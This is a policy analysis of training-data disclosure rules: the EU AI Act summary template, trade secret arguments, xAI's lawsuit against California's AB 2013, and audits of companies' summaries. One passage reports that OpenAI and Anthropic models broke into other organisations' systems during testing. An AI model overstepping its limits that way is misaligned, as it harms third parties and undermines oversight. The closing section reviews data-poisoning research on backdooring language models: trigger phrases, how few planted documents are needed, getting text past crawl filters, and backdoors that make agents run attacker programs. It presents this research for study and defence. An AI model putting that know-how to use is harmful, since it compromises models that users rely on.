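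**Proportions of the mix.** A company that mixes five sources in steps of 10% has 1,001 possible combinations. It can't train a large model on each of them, so it experiments with small models and extrapolates from the results. A rival that knew the final proportions could skip much of this work. Outsiders can't work them out from the names of the sources, and the directive's phrase about the "precise configuration and assembly" of components describes them almost exactly. The proportions would help a rival less if its own sources differed in quality from the company's, but they are still a strong candidate for a trade secret. xAI claims secrecy for its balance of text, images and audio, and for the size of its datasets. The claim about size is more convincing for exact figures than for a band that runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

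**Filtering rules.** Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, writes that companies find it easier to claim secrecy for "nuts and bolts" than for general descriptions. He points out that a company could disclose that it filters its data without revealing a new filtering method. Open Future adds that filtering software anyone can download isn't secret, although a company's settings for it could be. A rival that obtained the exact rules could apply them to its own copy of Common Crawl. Keyword lists and cut-off scores therefore probably qualify as trade secrets, but a statement that the company removed duplicate pages does not.

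### Ingredients and recipes

Bensamoun and colleagues, who wrote the French proposal, compare content to a list of ingredients and techniques to a recipe. They argue that a company can publish the precise list but not the recipe. The European AI Office used the same comparison for its own draft, which asked for much less detail, so the comparison alone doesn't settle how detailed the list should be.

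The comparison of training data to ingredients and training methods to a recipe works best for public data. Any AI company can download Common Crawl, just as any cook can buy tomatoes, so companies differ in what they do with the data. The comparison works less well for a company whose advantage is data that nobody else has found, as xAI claims to have. The Trade Secrets Directive does not distinguish ingredients from recipes, and a supplier's name can be a trade secret as easily as a method can. Bensamoun and colleagues depart from their own distinction when they treat the list of licensing contracts as secret, since licensed works are ingredients too.

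Their argument about value is better. They write that, while AI companies pay for chips, electricity and skilled staff, data is the only input whose commercial value people question. A company that considers the names of its sources too valuable to publish will struggle to argue that the works themselves are worth nothing.

Open Future would require companies to justify secrecy separately for each kind of information. The AI Office would first ask whether the information is a trade secret, and then whether the public interest in disclosing it is more important. On the first question, Open Future argues that readers couldn't reconstruct a company's data from a summary. But the industry worries that rivals would learn where to look for data, which they could do without reconstructing anything. Open Future's case on the second question is stronger because of Article 1(2)(b) of the Trade Secrets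 Directive. Open Future also cites the directive's Recital 21, under which the protection of trade secrets should not undermine the public interest, but that recital is about the remedies courts can order, so it adds little here.

### Does the template follow the directive?

The Commission decided in advance how much every company must disclose about each kind of source, instead of requiring companies to justify their trade secrets one by one.

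| Information | Does it meet the three conditions? | What the template requires |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a large, well-known public dataset | Probably not | Name and link |
| Use of a small public dataset | Only if it is obscure | General description |
| Crawled domains | The full list possibly, single entries hardly | Top 10%, or fewer for small companies |
| Licensing deal already announced | No, except for its terms | Yes or no |
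| Licensing deal not announced | Probably | Yes or no |
| Proportions of the mix | Probably | Nothing, only a size band per modality |
| Filtering rules | Yes, if specific and not public | General description of measures against illegal content |

The template lets companies withhold some information that isn't secret. If an AI company announces a licensing deal with a news agency in a press release, it can still answer "yes" to the summary's question about licensing and leave out the agency's name. Yet companies must name private datasets from other suppliers if those datasets are publicly known. The Commission points out that rightsholders already know their own contracts, so they may not need the information, but that doesn't make it secret. Similarly, a company may leave The Pile unnamed if it falls below the 3% threshold, although nearly everyone in the field knows the dataset.

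For crawled domains, by contrast, the Commission required companies to publish part of a list that may well be a trade secret. It evidently decided that website owners' interest in knowing the largest domains outweighed secrecy. The 10% limit makes some sense, because rivals already know the largest websites and would learn most from seeing the smaller ones listed. But the owners of smaller sites have the greatest need to know whether their sites were crawled, and the Commission only recommends that companies answer their individual requests. Answering one owner at a time reveals very little to a rival, so secrecy is a weak reason for leaving this voluntary.

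The directive therefore doesn't explain the template's levels of detail. It would have allowed the Commission to require more, and the Commission made a policy choice under Recital 107 about where to stop. The Commission could instead have required names by default and let companies withhold an item if they gave a reason. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes a roughly similar approach in California's SB 53, a law on the safety of advanced AI that lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. Under a similar EU rule, the AI Office would have to judge many such claims, and companies would have an incentive to make too many of them. Fixed rules are easier to enforce, but they also let companies withhold details when they have no trade secrets to protect.

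### California's law as a test

California has its own law on training data, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), and xAI's lawsuit against it has forced a court to examine the trade secret claim. The governor signed the law in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems available to Californians and applies to releases since January 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their website, covering twelve topics. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) lists them:

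- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a range
- the types of data points
- whether the data is under copyright or other intellectual property rights, or in the public domain
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
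- how the developer cleaned or processed it
- when the developer collected it
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Several of these topics go further than the EU template, which doesn't require providers to explain why they chose their data or how they cleaned it for quality. AB 2013 also has no exception for trade secrets. But it doesn't set a standard form, a threshold for naming datasets or a requirement to list websites, and it carries no penalty of its own. Sokhansanj expects the state to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

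OpenAI and Anthropic complied without naming any datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Both covered all twelve topics, OpenAI in a short narrative and Anthropic in a numbered list. They described broad categories, such as public information, data from partners, user data, data that people created for training, and synthetic data. Both said the data may include copyrighted material, and Anthropic added that it uses a general-purpose web crawler.

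xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and posted a limited disclosure of its own the next day. It argues that the sources and sizes of its datasets and its cleaning methods are trade secrets, because rivals would immediately acquire whatever sources they lacked. In American law, trade secrets can be property, and the Constitution forbids the government to take property for public use without compensation. xAI therefore calls AB 2013 an unlawful taking. It also argues that the law compels speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and that it is too vague, since a developer can't tell whether a "high-level" summary means 100 words or 100 pages. The EU largely avoided this last objection by issuing a form.

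In its motion, xAI objects to the law's requirements on intellectual property, consumer data and data cleaning only "to the extent" that developers must give more than a "yes" or "no". The Commission chose yes-or-no questions for licensed data and user data. xAI also cites court orders that keep training data confidential in copyright lawsuits, but those orders cover far more sensitive material than a public summary would contain.

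Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would reveal xAI's secrets. If xAI has a special way of dividing data between pre-training and post-training, for example, AB 2013 doesn't require the company to disclose it. Sokhansanj adds that the filings by OpenAI and Anthropic weaken xAI's case. If California accepts them as sufficient, xAI would have to show that its own summary would reveal something that theirs did not. In xAI's favour, Hattingh says that the public's need to know is less obvious than it is for, say, food ingredients, and that disclosure to regulators might meet part of that need.

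Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. According to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), he accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too abstract. PPC Land reports that xAI had not alleged that it used unique datasets, that its datasets were unusually large or small, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The company had also acknowledged that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use".

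The ruling leaves open whether a more specific claim would succeed. To prove a secret, a company has to describe it to the judge, but courts can receive such evidence confidentially. EU law also lets courts limit who sees the evidence and attends the hearings. A company that asserts a secret only in general terms has therefore usually chosen to do so. Like xAI's complaint, the lobby paper in the German register is weak because it is this general, although a lobbyist doesn't have to prove anything.

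On free speech, Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but did not find it likely. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily, and found it hard to believe that no consumer could use them. He found too little evidence in the record to decide on vagueness, and noted that xAI used the word "dataset", which it called unclear, throughout its own complaint.

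xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its reply brief of September 2026, it argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California answers that xAI hasn't identified a single trade secret that it would have to publish, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, an article in a newsletter on AI. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises its brief in support of the law, in which it argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to rules that give people accurate information about commercial products.

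The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. It is deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the lawsuit continues. The proceedings before Bernal are on hold until it rules, and developers still have to publish their summaries.

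## What companies have published and how the rule is enforced

OpenAI, Google and Mistral all released new models in the first four months after the duty to publish took effect, and none of them used the template. Instead, each published a single passage in its model's technical documents, which Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reprints. OpenAI's passage for GPT-5 mentions "information that is publicly available on the internet", along with information from partners, users and human trainers. Google's passage only lists roughly the same kinds of source as the template, such as crawlers and commercial licences. Mistral's passage discloses that the company trained on conversations from its own chatbot. None of the three gives a size band or names a dataset or website.

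Open Future suggests two reasons. Companies may have been delaying, each waiting for another to publish first, because the AI Office couldn't fine anyone before August 2026. They may also have been reluctant to show that all large developers train on much the same data, namely everything public they can get. If they do, their lists of top domains would be almost identical and reveal no trade secrets. The first explanation fits the timing, since most summaries appeared shortly before or after enforcement began. Nobody can test the second until companies publish their lists.

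In January 2026, six months after the template came out, Blankvoort and colleagues from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin and Mozilla searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers: Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-model company Bria AI. They also assessed a file that Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model, because its structure resembled the template. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral didn't reply.

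According to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*, the Commission was willing to impose fines but was still assessing whether the duty applied to the newer models immediately or only from August 2027.

In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small teams could publish a good summary, well-funded companies could too. The comparison is only partly fair, because the small teams had little to disclose, whereas a company that runs its own crawler has to rank its domains and decide what to say about its suppliers. But ticking a size band or answering yes or no about user data takes hardly any work, and in January the largest companies hadn't done even that on the template.

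### How many summaries exist

The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, and thought that 20 models lacked one. Its online tracker of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 missing ones in early December. The number of summaries doubled in four months, but the share of listed models that had one stayed at about two thirds.

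The total of 80 slightly overstates the industry's compliance. Microsoft published 20 of the summaries, including those for Phi-1, Phi-2 and Phi-3, which came out before the duty began and don't need one until August 2027. Of the 46 missing summaries, 14 are for Google models, such as the video generator Veo 3.1 and several Gemini Flash models. Anthropic has published summaries for Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, but AIAL found none for Opus 4.1, 4.5 or 4.6.

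In mid-2026, Maynard attributed the absence of Anthropic, Mistral and xAI mostly to the transitional deadline. That can't fully explain Mistral's absence, because it released its 3-series models in December 2025.

The true number of missing summaries could be lower or higher than 46. AIAL counted a summary as missing if it looked and found nothing, but summaries are hard to find because no official register exists. Companies publish them on legal pages, in code repositories or on help pages, and AIAL writes that it found some almost by accident, so a few of the 46 may exist. On the other hand, AIAL complained in August that Moonshot, Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi and Huawei had released notable models without a summary, and none of these companies is on the December list. GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the duty began, is not on the list either, though a summary for a related model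 may cover it.

MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary in August, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since published theirs.

### How AIAL grades a summary

Blankvoort and colleagues score each summary on up to 242 questions, each about one piece of information on the form, such as whether the provider gave a contact address. The scorer awards 1 for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a missing or useless one, then multiplies the score by a weight that reflects the question's importance. Questions that don't apply aren't counted. For example, a provider that didn't use synthetic data loses no points for leaving the follow-up questions about it blank.

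Every question also belongs to one of six quality dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness determine the transparency grade, while accessibility and comprehension determine the usefulness grade. Both grades run from A+ to F. The questions cover the seven parts of the form and the document itself, including whether it is easy to find and download.

The study's method has several weaknesses. One person scored each summary and another checked the result, with no recorded disagreements. But a checker who has already seen a score is less likely to object than someone who scores the document independently, so the lack of disagreement is weak evidence that the scores are reliable. The authors set the weights themselves and acknowledge that they did not consult copyright holders, companies or regulators. Mozilla funded the study, and one of its authors, Gahntz, also helped write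 the rival template that asked for much more detail.

The published figures also don't match the paper's stated method, which is to average the section scores. Bria 3.2's eight section scores for transparency average 92.5%, but the paper reports 87.0%. The reported score probably pools all the questions instead, which gives longer sections more weight. The difference matters for the grades, since Bria got a B+ while Apertus, the Swiss model, got an A with 92.9%.

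"Correctness" is perhaps the hardest dimension for an outsider to judge. AIAL can see that an answer is in the wrong field or contradicts another one, but it can't look at the training data. As Maynard points out, nobody outside the company confirms that a "no" answer is true.

AIAL treats optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that volunteer information. A company that answers everything the law requires but leaves the optional fields empty therefore loses marks, so a C does not show that it broke the law. Companies with little to disclose, by contrast, score very well. Bria says that it trained only on licensed data, about which the template asks very little. It scored 100% for transparency in all six sections on sources and processing, and lost marks only for the document and the general information. Its usefulness grade was an A, although a bare "yes" on licensing gives copyright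 holders almost nothing to act on.

### The grades in December 2026

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
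| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The AI Accountability Lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by then. Nearly three quarters of them got a C or C+ for transparency, and 27, including every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, got a D+ or worse for usefulness. Differences of half a grade mean little with this method, but the gap between the open European models at the top and the commercial ones in the middle is too wide for the choice of weights to explain.

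Phi-4's file deserves its place at the bottom. In response to the question about whether it used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The file omits the questions on user data. Blankvoort and colleagues weren't sure that Microsoft meant it as the legally required summary. Microsoft's newer models do better, with a C+ and a C for MAI Code 1 Flash.

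### A strong summary and one from a leading company

Apertus is a family of open language models, and its developers published one summary for four of them. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend the summary as an example for other companies, though they criticise it for including superfluous details. The developers followed the template closely, filled in every field and stated where a section doesn't apply. The summary's lowest score was 47.6%, for the clarity of its general information.

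OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is dated 2 September 2026, one day before the model's release in the EU, so it met the deadline. It is seven pages long and follows the template's structure. The comparison below uses OpenAI's text and, for Apertus, AIAL's scores and the answers that Maynard collected.

| Part of the form | Apertus | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Four named models | GPT-6 Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle" |
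| Modalities | Text | Text, image, audio and video, all in the top size band |
| Public datasets | Full marks on every question | "text from Common Crawl" and a general description of the rest |
| Licensed data | No | Neither yes nor no, but "Other" |
| Crawled data | No crawling of its own | One named crawler, a collection period and categories of websites |
| User data | No | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
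| Opt-outs and illegal content | Full marks | robots.txt, and measures that "may include" several kinds of filter |

Apertus had far less to disclose, so the fairest comparison is on public datasets, which both developers used. OpenAI ticks text, image, video and audio for public datasets but names only one, Common Crawl, under text. Under the 3% rule, OpenAI could leave out every image dataset only if none exceeded the threshold, which would require at least 34 datasets. The same goes for audio and video. That is possible but very unlikely for all three modalities at once.

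The form's licensing field is meant to disclose only whether a company licensed training data, and the only options are "yes" and "no". OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked it, explaining that its partnerships "may include" rights to show partners' content to users or access to archives that aren't public. A newspaper publisher still can't tell whether OpenAI licensed any training data.

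The crawling section is the most informative but also has the most serious gap. OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, and says that it respects robots.txt and isn't designed to get around paywalls. It gives the collection period as "Approximately March 2013 – May 2026". OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so either somebody else collected the oldest material or the date refers to the age of the pages. A thirteen-year range is of little use to a publisher that added an opt-out in 2024, because it doesn't show whether the publisher's pages were collected before or after that.

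OpenAI fills in the field for domain names with types of site, including patent repositories, government resources, "document-hosting and sharing services" and "region-specific portals". It doesn't name any of these services or portals, so a novelist can't search them for copies of her book. The words "book", "fiction", "news" and "music" don't appear in the summary, although the template gives fiction and press articles as examples of content to mention.

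The answers on user data are easy to misread. OpenAI ticks "no" for data from interactions with the AI model and "yes" for data from its other products, where it names ChatGPT, even though a ChatGPT conversation is an interaction with an OpenAI model. The "no" is probably correct in the narrow sense that nobody had talked to GPT-6 Astra before its release, but a user who reads only that answer would conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on her prompts.

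OpenAI lists three of its earlier models, GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, as sources of synthetic data but doesn't link to any summaries. AIAL couldn't find summaries for two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, so readers may not be able to trace the training data back very far. OpenAI also says it used "specialized internal and third-party models" without naming them.

OpenAI writes in its summary that it takes steps to apply a site's GPTBot instructions to public web datasets too, "where those signals are available". If it does so reliably, publishers that block GPTBot but not Common Crawl are protected from both OpenAI's own crawling and its use of public datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how much material this removed.

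### The gaps AIAL found in August

Besides the missing Common Crawl versions, AIAL reported in its August review that no provider had named the websites it crawled and that some, including Mistral, did not identify their crawlers. It also criticised wording that sounds informative but commits the company to nothing, such as Anthropic's statement that "some data" was collected up to a certain date and Microsoft's that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content.

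AIAL concludes that most companies "are trying to box-tick their way out" of compliance. That is a guess about motives, and some gaps are more serious in law than others. The domain list is clearly mandatory. The template doesn't expressly require companies to state which version of Common Crawl they used, though a link to the right release would identify it.

The missing domain lists make it harder to tell whether a company trained on a particular site's content. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped users' comments to train Claude. A site as large as Reddit would almost certainly be in the top 10% of any broad crawl, so a proper list would do much to settle whether Anthropic had copied from it. AIAL found no domains in Anthropic's summaries, and no mention of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits.

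It also found that companies interpret "model" differently. Google wrote one document for a whole family of models, which the template allows only where the content is identical. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries, which often differed in important ways. This suggests that a family summary can easily hide differences between models, though it doesn't prove that Google's does.

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra came out almost four weeks after this review and repeats several of the gaps. It lists categories instead of domains, cites Common Crawl without a version or link, and says that "some data" was collected no later than 6 August 2026, so other data could be newer. The six OpenAI summaries that AIAL has graded, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, all received the same grades, C+ and D+. Microsoft's usefulness grade for its image models rose slightly, from D+ for MAI-Image-2 to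 C for MAI-Image-2.6.

AIAL contacted the four developers whose summaries it had assessed in January, and only the Apertus team replied. The team accepted the criticisms and said it would take them into account next time. The summary for Apertus v1.5 nevertheless got a B+ for transparency, down from the A that the first summary got.

### What the AI Office can do

To oversee general-purpose models, the AI Office can demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92, and request corrective measures under Article 93, according to Martino Lena (2026) in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. As a last resort, it can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

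Article 91 is probably the most important of these powers for the summary. The Office doesn't check training data work by work, but that limit doesn't stop it from asking a company for its ranking of crawled domains and comparing the top 10% with what it published. Outsiders can't make that comparison. The Office could also ask OpenAI how many public image datasets it used, which would show whether the company was right to name none.

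If a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not replying, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises companies to check that their summary, copyright policy and technical documentation are consistent, which is sensible because the Office can now read them together.

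### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received one, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and included additional questions for models with systemic risk. Mätzler represents AI companies before the Office and describes its approach before August as very cooperative.

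The Commission hasn't published the companies' names. A spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, and the requests are a preliminary step before any formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

The requests cover at least missing summaries. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published a summary or hadn't answered informal requests about copyright. It's unclear from her account whether the Office also questioned companies that published summaries with vague answers in required fields. Those cases are probably harder, since a company can argue about how much detail is enough. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral didn't immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

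OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra summary, which had no domain names, nine days after the requests went out. If OpenAI had been asked about the domains missing from its earlier summaries, the question had no visible effect by then. In December the AI Accountability Lab still described the Office as investigating compliance with the summary rule.

Safety incidents seem to have taken priority. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Both voluntarily gave the Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. When Virkkunen described the requests in a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she mentioned security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, but not training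 data.

The order of priorities is easy to defend, because a model that breaks into other companies' systems is a more urgent problem than an incomplete form. The Office is also small. Agence Europe reported before the new powers began that it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. But checking whether a summary contains domain names takes a few minutes and no technical expertise, so limited staff can't explain much delay in doing it.

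Mätzler reports that the Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. The whistleblower tool could matter a great deal for the summary, because copyright holders can complain that a field is empty, but only someone inside a company is likely to know that an answer is false.

### Whether the template will change

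The European Commission had not used its right to revise the template by early December 2026. In its reply to Parliament's copyright resolution, it said that the AI Office would assess whether summaries conform to the template, and it repeated that they should list the top 10% of domains. Companies can't reasonably claim that the Commission's position on listing domains is unclear.

A separate consultation on copyright, which closed on 3 November, covered the use of protected works in AI among other subjects, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). It could lead to new copyright rules, but it isn't a review of the template.

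Blankvoort and colleagues propose adding a field to the form that states whether a model is new or a modified version of another, with a link to the original model's summary or a reason why there is none. They also want fuller instructions for each field, and tests with the people meant to use the summaries. Their most practical proposal is a central portal, run by the AI Office, where companies would fill in the summary online. Readers would no longer have to search scattered web pages for the documents, and the portal could reject "region-specific portals" as an answer to a question about domain names.

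## Data poisoning and the claim that disclosure weakens security

AI companies want the summary kept general to protect trade secrets, but also because they say detail could make their models less safe. CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE want model safety protected, and the lobby paper *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* claims that summaries jeopardise "model security". None of the three explains how. The most plausible danger is data poisoning, in which somebody plants content in training data to change how a model behaves.

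### Planted text and accidental errors

Training data contains a lot of bad material that nobody planted, such as wrong dates, spam and satire that a model may learn as fact. This material can do harm, but random errors tend to contradict one another and are outweighed by a much larger amount of correct text. Planted documents reinforce one another, and if they concern a phrase that appears nowhere else, nothing in the data contradicts them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, note that large models cope well with random noise, but tiny amounts of deliberately misleading data can produce specific mistakes.

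Most poisoning experiments plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase or topic. Without the trigger the model works normally, so a company can test it thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

### How little planted text is enough

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer. An attacker who had to poison 0.1% of 260 billion tokens would need to plant 260 million tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage matters. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

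They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. The team planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random places in the data to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger, and ran each combination three times. They measured success by perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger was enough to indicate visibly degraded text.

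The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of three novels. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

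The number of planted examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many planted examples the attack needed. A possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution.

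The figure of 250 documents applies to a very simple behaviour, writing gibberish. An attacker would gain more from a model that leaks data or gives subtly false advice. Souly and colleagues put the documents straight into the training data, so they didn't test how hard it is to get them there. They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives post-training. In a separate test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

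### Getting into the data and surviving later training

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to estimate how much text that outsiders post on other people's websites would end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of pages in a Common Crawl sample. When they replaced comments with planted text, 71.9% of the replacements survived when software extracted the text from the page. Only 5.5% of the resulting documents then passed the quality filters of an open model's developers. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the data would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. Their estimate depends on one set of filters, and stricter filters would let less through.

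The evidence on whether post-training removes the effects of poisoning is mixed. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), an earlier study poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data with four different aims. Three of the four behaviours lasted through post-training, and the exception was jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Poisoning at a rate of 0.1% raised the favoured company's score by about 19 percentage points at every model size. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%.

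Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted to make the models download and run an attacker's program. They then turned the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. After three stages of clean post-training, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest, counting a prompt as a success if the model misbehaved in at least one of 32 attempts. These rates are for a trigger that can occur in a user's own files. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, the highest rate was 10.5%.

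The conflict may arise because the two behaviours are quite different. Ordinary chat data can probably remove a slight preference between carmakers because it contains many balanced comparisons, but it contains nothing about an unusual link between a file name and a command. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean training on people's preferences between answers deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The same method barely changed the backdoors that Hu and colleagues had planted earlier, in pre-training. Post-training therefore sometimes removes poison, but a company can't rely on it.

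Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts of planted text with the rare trigger. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts in a single run. A run with 20 times as much planted text reached only 0.8%, so chance accounts for much of the difference. The 2,500 documents were ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish, yet they barely produced this more complicated behaviour. The right conclusion from the 2025 study is probably that the required amount doesn't grow with the dataset but does depend on what the attacker wants the model to do.

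None of these pre-training experiments went beyond 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they couldn't afford to test it. *ToxScreen* (2026) reached 70 billion parameters by poisoning existing models in fine-tuning, with up to 10% planted examples. At that size, one backdoor made the model write negatively about a particular person every time. Another, meant to make its tone negative in general, worked only 8% of the time. Hughes, Xing and colleagues found no steady trend with size.

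### Searching for poison

A company can check its data for poison before training. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and an AI judge on poisoned fine-tuning data. Most configurations found none of the planted examples, which read like ordinary training examples. Filters do better on some other kinds of data. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned images that suppressed a variety of attacks in 19 test configurations, though it wrongly flags some clean examples and attackers may adapt to it.

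Even a good filter may not be enough if the attacker needs so few documents. If 250 are sufficient, an attacker can defeat a filter that catches 99% of planted text by getting 25,000 documents into the data it screens. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend controlling which sources enter the data and checking an agent's actions before it carries them out.

A company can also examine the finished model for backdoors. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 poisoned models and found that no method they tried reliably found every backdoor, even assuming that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about. The simplest method, trying thousands of short strings, ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 tests. That result overstates how well the method works, because the researchers always included the real trigger among the candidates. More sophisticated searches found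 strings that made the models misbehave but never the planted trigger.

Poisoned models tend to repeat fragments of the text used to poison them. The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) uses this tendency to detect them without knowing the backdoor's behaviour in advance. It found 36 of 41 poisoned models that gave a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The largest model had 14 billion parameters. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated samples was related to the trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found part of the trigger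 in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models by analysing only the weights, but the method is less reliable if the attacker anticipates it.

All of these methods for finished models need access to the weights, so outsiders can't use them on a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra. For most people, the public summary is one of the few sources of information about whether such a model could have been exposed to poisoned data.

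### What falls below the thresholds

The European Commission's template has no question about poisoning. Its question on removing harmful material concerns illegal content, and planted text is usually legal. The only clues to poisoning are the names of sources, and whether a source must be named depends on its share of the data. With a 3% threshold, a company that trained on 5 trillion tokens of public text could leave a dataset of up to 150 billion tokens unnamed.

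| Planted text | Tokens | The largest unnamed dataset is bigger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 250 documents, gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | 420,000 | about 360,000 |
| 2,500 documents, harmful command, rarely successful (Hu and colleagues) | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, harmful command, often successful (Hu and colleagues) | 100 million | 1,500 |

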